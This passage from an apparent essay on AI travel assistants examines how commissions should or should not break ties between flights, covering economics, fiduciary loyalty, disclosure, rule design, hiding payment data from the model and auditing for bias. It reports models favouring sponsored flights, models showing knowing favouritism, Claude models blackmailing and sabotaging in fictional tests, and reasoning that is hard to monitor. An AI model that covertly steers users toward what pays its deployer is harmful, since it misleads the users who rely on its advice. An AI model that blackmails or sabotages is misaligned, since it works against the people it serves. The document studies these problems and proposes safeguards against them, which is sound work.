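The premise that the profit keeps the service free also conflicts with the premise that the user loses nothing. In the earlier example of a million decisions, an adviser that simply follows its estimates recommends the sponsored flight half the time, which earns the site $20 million. Giving the sponsor every tie within $2 adds $355,000, or less than 2%, and the service could surely stay free without that. Widening the tie band to $40 adds $6.9 million, which might keep the service free, but it costs users $3.4 million.

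Users may already be paying for the service through their fares. Edelman and Wright report in *Price Coherence* that airlines pay online travel agencies about $3 per flight segment, or $12 for a typical American round trip with connections, and that few users would willingly pay that themselves. When a ticket costs the same with or without the agency, travelers save nothing by booking directly. Edelman and Wright find that this inflates prices and encourages people to overuse intermediaries.

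### Small losses that look like ties

Unlike the identical seats, Flights A and B may differ in value to the user, and the adviser has only an estimate of which is better. Letting profit decide within a $40 band costs users about $3.40 per decision. A coin toss within the band costs them the same, so this objection applies to any rule that ignores the estimate. Following the estimate, or showing both flights, would be better for the user.

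A site could reply by offering compensation. With the $40 band, it could refund $3.40 to every user and keep about $3.5 million of its extra $6.9 million. Users would break even on average, although about 17 in 100 would end up roughly $16 worse off. This is a good argument if the site actually pays the refund, but if it only points out that it could, it has taken $3.4 million from its users. With a $120 band the argument fails either way, because users lose more than the site gains.

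Letting profit decide ties also gives the adviser a reason to find more of them, as human advisers on commission do without noticing. If the commission rises from $40 to $400 and the flights stay the same, nothing has changed for the user. An adviser that then finds more ties is letting profit influence whether it judges the options to be tied, as well as which one it recommends.

The best reply is to have the model compare the flights before it learns which one pays the site, as suggested earlier, and to fix the width of the band in advance. Someone other than the site would have to set that width.

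### When sellers compete on commission

So far the commission has been a fixed $40. In practice sellers choose what to pay, and they will respond to any rule that lets payment influence advice.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, analyse two firms that sell through one adviser. The adviser earns commissions but also cares whether the customer gets the more suitable product, perhaps because of liability, reputation or conscience. Let *s* be the dollar value the adviser places on getting this right, and let *q* be its estimate of the chance that Flight B is the more suitable flight. Recommending Flight B is worth its commission plus *q* × *s* to the adviser. Recommending Flight A is worth that flight's commission plus (1 − *q*) × *s*. The adviser therefore recommends Flight B whenever *q* is at least

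1/2 − (commission on B − commission on A) / 2*s*

If the deployer earns a $40 commission on Flight B and nothing on Flight A, the threshold is 48% when *s* is $1,000 and 40% when *s* is $200. Any difference in commission decides an exact tie, and it also decides more near ties when the adviser gives less weight to the user's interests.

If Flight A's airline also pays $40, the threshold returns to 50%. Inderst and Ottaviani show that competition makes two firms with equal costs pay equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares. Commissions are higher when the adviser cares less and when more customers are close calls. A seller that raises its commission pays the increase on every sale but wins over only the customers near the threshold, so the increase is worthwhile only if there are many of them.

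This analysis takes the products as given, so it doesn't show what happens to their quality. The earlier numbers suggest a problem. Suppose the site has a $40 band and gives every tie to whichever airline pays more. Flight A's airline pays nothing, and the site recommends its flights 33% of the time. The airline has $41 per ticket to spend on winning customers:

| How the airline spends $41 per ticket | Its share if ties go to the higher payer | Its share if the adviser follows its estimate |
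|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 33% | 50% |
| Lower fare | 50% | 68% |
| Commission | 67% | 50% |

Under the tie-breaking rule, the airline gains more by paying the site than by cutting its fare. Flight B's airline can respond by offering the site $42, and travellers get none of this money.

Defenders of commissions can reasonably reply that a commission helps to show which seller has lower costs. An airline with lower costs makes more on each ticket, so it can afford to pay more for a sale. If two flights suit the user equally well, sending her to that airline saves real resources. Inderst and Ottaviani find that when the adviser cares a great deal about suitability, the lower-cost firm sells too little, and mandatory disclosure makes this worse by reducing its commission more than its rival's.

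Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* quotes Ottaviani as concluding that competition through commissions "adds efficiency". But according to the article, disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. A travel site is fairly close to that case, since its users can seldom judge the advice afterwards.

A high commission can also come from a high price. In *Intermediation and Steering*, Teh and Wright (2022) study an intermediary that considers both prices and commissions when it recommends a firm. Steering raises both prices and commissions, and prices rise as more firms compete, the reverse of the usual pattern. Consumers benefit from the intermediary only if searching for themselves would be hard enough.

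Evidence from British mortgages supports each side in part. Robles-Garcia (2018), in *Competition and Incentives in Mortgage Markets*, found that a mortgage paying the broker £100 more had, on average, a 2% higher share of that broker's sales. But small new banks tended to pay higher commissions and also offered the cheapest deals on many products. In her simulations, banning commissions reduced consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 25%. Brokers charged households more, so more households went directly to lenders, where large banks had an advantage because of their branch networks. Mortgage prices rose by 11%. Capping commissions at the median raised consumer surplus by 10%.

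The simulated ban removed the payment, whereas a rule about ties could leave the payment in place and stop it from influencing the advice. In Robles-Garcia's model, brokers and lenders bargain over whether the broker will offer the lender's products, so a lender can pay a commission for access to customers without the broker favoring its products. A travel site could charge every airline the same $40 per booking, which would help fund its free assistant and give it no reason to prefer Flight B. This seems the best answer to the free-service argument, though a large airline might refuse to pay the standard rate.

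Steering can also give sellers power in a market that looks competitive. In *Market Power in Mortgage Pricing*, Zhang, Barwick and colleagues (2026) linked 81,306 American estate agents to 102,860 loan officers. They found that 85% of the agents sent more than 40% of their clients to three or fewer loan officers, and they argue that these networks help keep mortgage rates high. A popular assistant that settled every tie in favour of one airline could concentrate sales in a similar way.

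### Loyalty and the wrong kind of reason

The objections so far concern harm to users, at least in the long run. On another view of loyalty, the $40 is the wrong kind of reason for an adviser to act on, even if nobody is harmed.

Joseph Raz gives the example of Colin, who has promised to decide about his son's schooling based only on the boy's interests. Paying for a private school would stop Colin from writing his book. That is a real reason against the school, but his promise bars him from acting on it. Raz calls such a promise an exclusionary reason, which Heuer (2023) describes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* as a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind.

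An adviser that has promised to consider only the user's interest is in Colin's position, even with the two identical seats. The user's interest doesn't favour either reseller, and the promise rules out using the $40 to decide. The adviser could choose by coin toss without acting on its own interest. If it never promised or implied that it would consider only the user's interest, this objection doesn't apply, even if it chooses the same seat.

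Courts have found breaches of loyalty where the client lost nothing. Galoob and Leib describe Elliot Friedman, an Alaskan lawyer who paid himself early from money he held in trust. His eventual fees exceeded what he took, and no client was harmed, but the court still held that he had breached his duty. In a Delaware case, the directors of Nine Systems refinanced the company at a fair price but still breached their duties, partly because they deliberately met when the only independent director couldn't attend.

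Theorists still disagree about the minimum that loyalty requires, as Gold (2013) notes in *The Loyalties of Fiduciary Law*. The legal scholar Lionel Smith defends a view based on motive. According to Smith's *The Cough Drops on Loyalty*, Lionel Smith's opponent Steve Smith holds that loyalty depends only on whether a person has objectively accomplished the task. On Steve Smith's view, a user who asked for the best seat and got it has no complaint.

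Contractarians, who base a fiduciary's duties on what the two sides would have agreed in advance, can also defend the commission. Suppose the site let users choose between a $40 band and a fee that replaced the lost revenue. The fee would be about $6.90 per decision and the band costs users about $3.40, so a well-informed user should accept the band. With a $120 band, she should pay the $16.40 fee to avoid an average loss of $21. Users might therefore well agree to a narrow band if the site really would charge the fee otherwise, though this hypothetical agreement isn't actual consent.

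Galoob and Leib hold in *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty* that an adviser is loyal only if her motives are compatible with robustly valuing the client's interests for their own sake. They don't require pure motives, so an adviser who considers the commission only after finding a true tie might meet this condition, but one who counts more cases as ties when the commission rises from $40 to $400 does not.

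Some philosophers doubt that a person can choose which reasons to act on. A site can more easily keep its commission from being one of the model's reasons, because it can leave the commission out of what it tells the model.

### Advice that the user thinks is disinterested

Suppose the assistant says of the two identical seats, "I'd take the second one." The user loses nothing on this booking, but she may conclude that the second reseller is better, return to it next month when it charges $30 more, and recommend it to friends.

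The site can answer this objection by telling her, "It's the same seat, so I picked the seller that pays us." That removes the false impression, and the site still keeps its $40. Most of the disclosure experiments found that clients discount biased advice too little, but this does no harm at a true tie, where following the advice costs them nothing. The objection therefore rules out hiding the commission but not taking it. If the tie is only an estimate, a user who discounts the advice too little can still lose money.

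### Four kinds of adviser

How far a user relies on the adviser being disinterested depends on who the adviser seems to work for.

If the assistant is in the app of the airline that runs Flight B, users will expect it to recommend Flight B. The car dealers in *Hopcraft* owed no duty of loyalty for a similar reason. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) explains that even an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act selflessly. A shop's own assistant may therefore settle ties by profit without saying so each time, but it must not pretend otherwise when a customer asks.

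The same recommendation is more misleading on a comparison site that looks neutral. Mr Johnson, the car buyer who won his claim in the *Hopcraft* case, had documents saying that the dealer chose from "a select panel of lenders" and recommended the product that "best meets your individual requirements". In fact, one lender had a right of first refusal. The UK Supreme Court considered this false impression highly relevant to whether his loan was unfair. A comparison site should either ignore its revenue when breaking ties or state in the answer itself that it takes revenue into account.

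The case for excluding profit altogether is stronger for financial and medical advisers. If two drugs seem equally good for a patient and the maker of one pays her doctor, she usually can't check the comparison, and a mistake could harm her health. She may also ignore good advice if she suspects that the payment influenced it. Inderst and Ottaviani quote a 1948 complaint by the American Medical Association that some physicians chose the surgeon who would give them the largest share of the fee over the one best suited to operate. An adviser could reply that the payment makes advice affordable for people who would otherwise go without. This is a serious point about free financial advice, but a flat payment that doesn't depend on the recommendation would also fund it.

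A developer's claim to the $40 commission is weakest when the user pays for her personal agent. A user who pays $20 a month for an agent to book her travel has already paid for the service that the commission was supposed to fund. The agent should pass the commission on to her or ignore it. The developer could also sell a cheaper plan that lets sponsors win ties, provided customers understand what they are giving up.

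### What the user would have to agree to

In both English and American law, a client's consent could justify a practice that would otherwise be disloyal, if the client knows all the material facts. Which facts are material depends on the circumstances.

If a commission can break ties, the user needs to know more than that it exists. Before she decides, the site should tell her which option pays it and how much, that the payment decides close calls, how much worse the sponsored option can be and still count as tied, and what the alternative is. The terms of use are the wrong place for this information. Mr Johnson hadn't read his documents, and the court questioned how far a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them.

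An assistant could make most of this disclosure in a short reply: "These flights look about equally good for you. We earn $40 if you book B, so I'd normally suggest it. A is $15 cheaper but lands forty minutes later. Shall I ignore the payment?" It would also have to explain how large a difference it treats as a tie. The user could then compare the flights and choose for herself, so the commission would matter only because some users will accept the suggestion anyway.

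An agent that books flights unattended can't ask every time, so it would need standing consent with a limit. A user might agree that the agent may choose a sponsored flight if it estimates that the flight is at most $5 worse for her, and if these losses total at most $50 a year. She should also be able to withdraw consent by saying so in the conversation. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people tend to manage advertising in a chatbot more through requests in the conversation than through a conventional disclosure interface.

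A short request to the model can stop most sponsored flight recommendations, but Maier and colleagues note that this kind of self-defence doesn't help with harmful products. Someone who needs money tonight can't realistically bargain over her adviser's commission on a payday loan. A user's consent to let sponsorship break ties shouldn't cover such products, because a harmful loan is worse than not borrowing and so there is no tie to break.

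### Positions that remain defensible

The argument that the user loses nothing does not justify an adviser that looks neutral but secretly lets profit settle its close calls. It holds only if the options are truly equal, the user forms no false belief that harms her later, and sellers do not change their behaviour in response. These conditions may hold for a single booking of one of two identical seats, but they will not hold for a policy covering a million close calls.

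A total ban on using profit to settle ties is defensible for advisers who have promised loyalty or seem to have promised it. Defending the ban requires assuming either that loyalty rules out acting on certain reasons even when nobody is harmed, or that nobody can reliably keep a narrow limit on which cases count as ties. Someone who accepts only the second assumption should relax the ban if enforcement of that limit improves.

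Letting profit break the tie, with disclosure, suits a comparison site that names the payment and shows both options in the same answer. This policy assumes that users understand the disclosure, and that the options counted as tied are close enough for users to lose little if they ignore it. A shop's own assistant can disclose less, assuming users realise they are talking to a seller. That is a safe assumption in an airline's app, but less safe when the assistant has a human name and calls itself "your travel adviser".

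A site could also charge every seller the same commission, so that its profit no longer depends on which flight the user books. This doesn't require agreement about what loyalty is. But it assumes that sellers will accept a single rate, and that the site won't replace the lost income with advertising fees or a larger margin on its own products.

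## How to write a tie-breaking rule for a model

A travel site or model developer that has chosen one of these positions still has to write it as a rule that a model can apply to two particular flights. "Prefer partner flights when comparable" is too vague, because the model has to guess how similar two flights must be to count as comparable. A usable rule specifies how large a difference still counts as a tie and how to choose between tied flights.

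To compare candidate rules, suppose the adviser knows little about the user and guesses that landing forty minutes earlier on Flight B is worth $12 to her. Flight B costs $15 more than Flight A, so Flight A comes out $3 ahead, which is within the $5 tie band.

### Five rules and the answers they give

The simplest rule leaves the $40 out altogether:

> Recommend the option you estimate is best for the user, however small its lead. Give no weight to what the deployer earns, or to anything that stands in for it, such as partner status or a place at the top of the list.

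The assistant recommends Flight A and adds that the two options are close. The rule offers no protection if the estimate is biased. If the assistant had valued the earlier arrival at $16, Flight B would have come out $1 ahead, and the assistant could have recommended it without breaking the rule. The rule also needs a fallback for exact ties, such as the same seat from two resellers.

A second rule hands the choice back to the user:

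> When your estimates for two options differ by $5 or less, do not name a winner. Show both, point out the difference most likely to matter, and ask a question if the answer could settle the choice.

Here the assistant would reply, "Flight A saves you $15, and Flight B lands forty minutes earlier. Do you have to be anywhere that evening?" This suits a conversation, but it returns the decision to users who wanted the assistant to make it, and a user who replies "just pick" still needs an answer. The site can also use the question to steer the user. GPT-6 Sol asked such a question when its prompt told it to ask only about the sponsored product's main strength.

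The choice can also be random:

> When your estimates differ by $5 or less, call the random-choice tool once, accept the result, and tell the user that you chose at random.

Each flight now has an even chance, which costs this user $1.50 on average, half of Flight A's lead. If three sponsored flights tie with Flight A, though, one of them wins the draw three times in four, so a site could get sponsored flights picked more often by listing near-duplicates.

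A fourth rule lets profit decide, within a fixed limit:

> If you estimate that the option that earns the deployer more is at most $5 worse for the user, recommend it. Say in the same answer that the payment decided the choice, how much the payment is, and what the other option offers. If the difference is more than $5, ignore the payment.

The assistant recommends Flight B, says that the site earns $40 from it, and mentions that Flight A is $15 cheaper. On the assumptions behind the earlier table of tie bands, a $5 band costs users about 5.5 cents per decision and brings the site an extra 89 cents. The site gains about sixteen times what users lose, which is the best argument for the rule. But the site still gains from finding more ties, and if it turned a $9 gap into a $4 one, the booking would appear to follow the rule.

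The last rule lets the deployer's interest count everywhere:

> Serve the user first, but give some weight to the deployer's revenue in every recommendation.

The equation that Wu and colleagues fitted to models' choices has this form, but somebody has to supply the weights to turn the wording into a rule. If a dollar for the site counts as five cents, as in the training score described earlier, the assistant recommends Flight A. As long as the commission stays at $40, this rule is equivalent to a $2 band. If the airline raises its offer to $400, the payment counts as $20, and the assistant would recommend Flight B even if it were $19 worse. By the earlier table, a $20 band costs users about a hundred times as much as a $2 one, and the airline can widen the band this way without any change to the site's instructions.

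An instruction without numbers has even less effect. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to weigh the customer and the booking site equally, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 35% of trials, down from 45% without the instruction. Even a 20% commission on that flight would have earned the site at most $300, less than the extra fare, so a model that gave each side's dollars equal weight would never have recommended it.

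The table shows how the rules' results change with a larger payment and a larger gap. Under the weighted rule, each dollar the site earns counts as five cents.

| Rule | Flight A $3 better, $40 commission | Flight A $3 better, $400 commission | Flight A $15 better, $400 commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the commission | A | A | A |
| Hand the choice back | User chooses | User chooses | A |
| Choose at random | Either | Either | A |
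| Profit decides within $5 | B | B | A |
| Weigh profit throughout | A | B | B |

The weighted rule is the only one under which a bigger payment changes the answer by itself, which seems reason enough to reject it. The other rules can be combined. In a conversation, the natural default is to hand the choice back to the user. If the user wants a single answer, the assistant can follow its estimate and settle exact ties at random. A site willing to tell users about the payment each time could use the $5 rule instead.

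### From search results to a recommendation

Whichever of the first four rules a site adopts, the order of the steps matters as much as the wording.

1. **Estimate.** The site's software passes the flights to the model without commissions, partner labels or the site's preferred order. The model puts a dollar value on each difference that matters to the user, and the software saves the figures.
2. **Ask.** If a plausible answer could change which flight leads, the model asks for it. It writes the question before anything reveals which flight pays. A user with a dinner at eight might value the earlier arrival at $30, which puts Flight B $15 ahead. One with a free evening might value it at $5, which puts Flight A $10 ahead.
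3. **Test.** The software subtracts one value from the other and checks whether the gap is $5 or less. It measures each new flight against the best one found so far, so that small losses can't build up. Either of the answers in the previous step would take the choice outside the band, and the model would simply recommend the better flight.
4. **Apply the rule.** If the gap is still inside the band, the rule decides. The software looks up the commission at this point, and only if the rule uses it.
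5. **Disclose.** The assistant tells the user what settled the choice. If Flight B won on its merits, the assistant still mentions the $40 and explains that the comparison came first.
6. **Record.** The site keeps the estimates, the question and answer, the band, the payment and the final wording.

Asking works only if users are willing to answer. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which some users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalisation if advertising were introduced. If a traveller keeps her plans to herself, the adviser has a weaker estimate and probably faces more ties.

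*Monetizing Intelligence* also describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted an AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising disclosure, because the AI seemed less neutral. That distrust is justified if the site lets profit settle ties, but a site that ignored its commission would lose the same trust undeservedly. Telling users that the comparison came first might help, although they can't check this.

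An estimate that the software saved before the model could see the $40 payment is much better evidence that the payment didn't affect the answer than the model's written reasoning is. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning that never mentions the $40 is therefore weak evidence that the payment had no effect.

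### Who sets the band

The site is the worst candidate to set the band, since a wider band raises its revenue. The model developer has less to gain from a single booking, but the site is its customer. If one developer allowed a $5 band and another allowed $50, some sites would choose the second developer's model for that reason. A regulator could prevent that by imposing a common limit, though it would be slow to adjust the limit and would need different limits for different products. The user knows best how much a few dollars matter to her, but few people will look for a setting that controls the band before booking a flight.

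In one workable division, the developer publishes a maximum width, the site chooses any width below it, and the user can reduce the chosen width to zero with a single sentence. The developer still has an incentive to attract sites with a generous maximum, but publishing the number at least lets outsiders compare developers.

It also matters whether the tie band is a percentage or a fixed amount. A band of 1% of the price is $5 on a $500 fare but $3,000 on a $300,000 mortgage, and few borrowers would call a $3,000 difference a tie. A fixed band of $5 becomes smaller relative to the price as the price rises. Estimates of a mortgage's lifetime cost are off by far more than $5, so two mortgages would almost never come within $5 of each other, and the lender's commission would almost never affect the choice.

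The rule needs two thresholds, because large decisions also come with large errors. An adviser that can't separate two mortgages that differ by less than $2,000 needs some way to proceed, and a $5 threshold doesn't provide one. Whenever the gap between options is within its margin of error, the adviser can ask more questions or hand the choice back, because the user then keeps the decision. The adviser should let profit break the tie only when the gap is below a small fixed amount that doesn't grow with its uncertainty. For loans, pensions and medicines, that amount should be zero, since misjudging the gap could seriously harm the user, even if the chance of doing so is small.

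### When the model can act on only one option

Suppose a user writes "book whatever's best by noon" and then can't be reached, so the agent has to buy a ticket without asking her. Being unable to ask doesn't weaken the agent's reason to pick Flight A, which is the estimated $3, so a site can't justify picking the flight that pays it by arguing that the agent has to pick something.

The case for letting profit decide is weaker when an agent makes the purchase than in a conversation, because the user learns about the payment only after the purchase. Unless she has agreed to that beforehand, the agent should follow its estimate and choose at random when there is an exact tie. If one fare allows free cancellation, the agent should count that toward the fare's value. It could then book that fare and send her the question it would have asked.

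A voice assistant that reads out a single answer has an easier job, because it can name Flight A and add that another flight lands forty minutes earlier for $15 more. If the search returned only one flight because the site sells only one airline, there is no tie to break, but the assistant should say how limited its search was.

### What a deployer may override

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications, the deployer outranks the user but can't change everything. If a developer makes the tie-breaking rule an ordinary default, the travel site can replace it with one line in a system prompt that the user never sees. But if the developer makes the whole rule unchangeable, a site can't adopt a stricter one, and a user who knowingly agreed to let ties go to sponsors in exchange for a cheaper plan can't have that arrangement.

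The rule therefore needs to be split between levels:

> A deployer may tell you to ignore its earnings or narrow the tie band, but it may not widen the band beyond the published limit. Do not present a choice as impartial if the deployer's earnings decided it, whatever the deployer's instructions, including confidential ones. If the user asks you to ignore those earnings, do so.

The mention of confidential instructions covers a case missing from OpenAI's October 2025 rule on quietly applied instructions. A user who wants the cheaper plan could raise the limit for herself after seeing what she would give up.

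This wording would be too strict for a shop's own assistant, which customers expect to promote the house brand. The developer could lift the ceiling when users can easily tell they are talking to a seller, but still forbid the model from pretending to be impartial. The model would then have to judge which kind of adviser it is, and a site could try to pass for a shop. If the signs conflict, such as when the assistant calls itself "your travel adviser", the ceiling should apply.

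### Keeping the commission out of the model's view

Telling a model to ignore the commission only partly works. When Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, whereas they fell to zero when a user first asked for a comparison table. The instructed model had still read about the sponsorship and had to disregard it.

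Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how badly models set information aside. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and a blind version left them out. The closer a model's answers to the two kinds of version, measured in log-odds, the better it set the information aside.

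| What the model received | Average distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| The same, told to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| The same, told to answer as if it didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the information. Showing the model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had received only the blind version worked, and both models mostly adopted that answer. Neither model is recent, and the information concerned race and gender rather than commissions, but the same design would be easy to copy. The travel site runs the comparison in a separate call that contains no payment data.

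Ordinary software, rather than the model, should remove the data. When Christian and Mazor had models write the blind version themselves, with instructions to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its attempts and the Qwen model did so in over three-quarters. Similarly, a "partner fare" badge or a consistent first place in the list could reveal the sponsor. The airline's name could too, if the model learned in training which airlines pay. Masking the names would prevent that, but it would also keep the model from using what it learned about an airline's reliability, so the software would have to supply punctuality and baggage terms instead.

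The separate call also creates a record of when the model overrides it. In a second test, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else after seeing the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time and the Qwen model 85%, and both followed it more often when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor interpret this pattern as knowing favouritism. If a travel site's blind call picks Flight A and the final answer recommends Flight B, the site can find the same kind of override in its log.

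A model that is never given the commission details can't answer a user who asks whether the site earns more from Flight B. The software therefore has to provide those details after it saves the recommendation, so the model that writes the reply can identify the sponsor.

### Ranking by separate software

The site can go further and have a short program choose the flight instead of the model. The model turns the conversation into dollar values, such as $12 for the earlier arrival. The program adds them up, checks whether the flights are close enough to count as tied, and picks one. It applies a $5 limit the same way every time, and the site can publish the criteria and weights, as the airline booking systems had to. The $12 still comes from the model, so the program does not correct any bias in it.

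It also leaves the wording to the model. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested how much wording affects decisions when the option stays the same. One model wrote messages for a travel site, and another played a traveller deciding whether to accept a package. The traveller considered each package twice, once with a message from an assistant told it was selling for commission and once with a plain factual description. Across 143 cases in which the traveller was close to changing its decision, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and 3.5 with another. The smaller effect became statistically significant only in a larger sample, where it was 3.0 points.

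Liu limited how far a message could shift a package's perceived value to 5% of the traveller's budget. On a $500 budget that is $25, far more than the $3 difference between Flights A and B. The travellers were simulated, so the figures don't show how many real people would be persuaded, but they suggest that a site needs to control the description as well as the ranking. For close calls, the site could use a fixed template that lists both fares and both arrival times, though the reply would sound stiffer. It could also have the blind call write the comparison and add the disclosure afterwards.

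### Training the principle

Hidden data and separate ranking both need a list of options with prices, which plenty of advice doesn't have. For example, a user mentions a late arrival, and the model suggests a night at an airport hotel, which may belong to the site's parent company. In such a conversation, the model follows the rule only if training has made the rule part of how it advises people.

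A developer could train the model on thousands of flight pairs with the correct choice marked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this approach. The researchers were trying to stop Claude models from blackmailing people and sabotaging research in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

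The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on three million tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens that closely imitated them, and better on a separate audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was essential, since misbehaviour stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution.

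For ties, the equivalent might be conversations in which a human travel agent asks whether she may let a commission settle a close call, and the model explains why she should compare the flights first. Nobody seems to have tried this. This lesson is also harder to learn than "don't blackmail", because a $3 tilt towards a sponsor doesn't look like wrongdoing, and the model may not notice that the principle applies.

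The reasons a developer gives for a tie-breaking rule could affect what the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual alignment training. Depending on which specification the documents discussed, two models with identical later training could end up with different values. A developer that explains the tie-breaking rule only as protection against overpriced flights might get a model that still favours the parent company's hotel when the price is fair. An explanation based on what the user trusts the adviser to do would also cover the hotel.

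Such training has limits even at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on close imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the sabotage tests when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Travel sites routinely rename their assistants, so a developer should teach the rule under many names and employers.

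A deployer could also train the model to stop following the rule. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encourages this. So a developer that wants the rule to last has to limit both what deployers may write in a prompt and what they may reward in training, such as booking revenue.

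## How to audit tie-breaking

A travel site can adopt the $5 rule in good faith and still run an assistant that favours its sponsors, because of earlier training or a stray line in a prompt. No single answer would reveal the bias, since "I'd take Flight B" is a reasonable reply to a close call. An auditor needs many answers and a way to tell whether they change depending on which option the site profits from.

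### The swap test

In a swap test, the auditor puts the same request to the assistant twice, once with Flight A as the sponsored option and once with Flight B. The fares, the times and the user's words stay the same. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so two answers prove little. Over many runs, the auditor can fit an equation similar to the one Wu and colleagues used:

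log-odds of recommending Flight A = *c* + *b* × *d* + *s* × *z*

Here *d* is how many dollars better Flight A is for the user, and *z* is +1 if Flight A is sponsored and −1 if Flight B is. The auditor estimates the other three numbers from the model's answers. The model's response to the user's gain is *b*, and its response to sponsorship is *s*. Any other preference for Flight A, such as one for its airline or for the first option in a list, goes into *c*.

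Dividing *s* by *b* gives the effect of sponsorship in dollars. If *b* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.8, this is $40, so sponsorship helps a flight as much as a $40 fare cut would. At an exact tie, with *c* at zero, the sponsored flight wins 69% of the time. If the commission is also $40, the model weights a dollar for the site the same as a dollar for the user.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* used the same kind of division to express the effect of a product's position on the page as an equivalent change in price. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and an increase of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

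The next table shows what a swap test should find under two of the tie-breaking rules and for a model with the $40 pull. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in how often the assistant recommends Flight A when the sponsorship moves from Flight B to Flight A.

| How much better Flight A is for the user | Ignore the commission | Profit decides within $5 | $40 pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
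| $3 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| $40 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| $200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A test with a $200 gap would find almost nothing wrong with the model in the last column. At $20 its lean is nearly as strong as at a tie, while a site that follows the $5 rule should show no effect. The most informative cases therefore lie just outside the site's stated band. The auditor should also estimate *s* separately inside and outside the band, because a single value can't describe a rule that switches off at $5.

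The rules that hand the choice back or pick at random also predict zero throughout. The auditor can tell them apart by checking whether the assistant names a winner inside the band, and should also repeat the test with a $400 commission, since a larger commission changes the answers under a rule that weighs profit throughout.

### How many trials

Suppose each flight is the sponsored one in half of the trials. An assistant that ignores sponsorship will then recommend the sponsored flight 50% of the time, whichever airline it prefers. If the true share is *p*, the auditor needs about this many independent trials to detect the difference:

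*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. The dollar figures below are again based on a *b* of 0.02 and a *c* of zero.

| Sponsored flight's share of exact ties | Sponsor's pull | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | $40 | 52 |
| 60% | $20 | 194 |
| 55% | $10 | 783 |
| 51% | $2 | about 19,600 |

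The last row has the same pull as the fine-tuned model that counts a dollar for the site as five cents. A site could automate 19,600 trials, but an outsider typing into a chat window could not run that many. The audit needs so many trials because a model with *b* at 0.02 is erratic. If the model followed its estimates exactly, a $2 pull would decide every exact tie, and the auditor would notice within a dozen trials.

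An auditor who finds no statistically significant bias should report the range of plausible values instead of announcing that the site passed. If the sponsored flight wins 101 of 194 ties, or 52%, the result is not significant, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 59%, and 59% would mean a pull of about $18. An auditor who tests twenty honest sites at the 5% level should also expect to accuse one of them.

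The trials have to be independent. Running one pair of flights 194 times measures only the lean on that pair, which may be unusual. If the auditor runs ten trials on each pair and the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the audit needs about 720 trials to give as much information as 194 independent ones.

Even a carefully designed audit can miss a small effect if it has too few cases. In Liu's test of sales messages, with one of the models playing the traveller, only five of 143 decisions changed, all towards accepting the package. Five changes would all go in the same direction by luck one time in 16, so the result could not be significant at the 5% level. When Liu then ran 270 cases, eight decisions changed, again all in the same direction, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time.

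### Building a close call

The auditor needs pairs of flights for which *d* is near zero, and must be able to defend that figure. The simplest pair is the same seat from two resellers at the same fare, which is a tie for every user. But this pair leaves out soft factors such as punctuality, where human advisers were biased by payment.

For flights that differ, the auditor can write a simulated user whose preferences determine how the flights compare. If the user says that landing forty minutes earlier is worth $15 to her, Flights A and B are equal, and each dollar added to Flight B's fare raises *d* by one. Li similarly fixed each simulated customer's preferences before the adviser asked anything, then ran every case with each product as the sponsored one.

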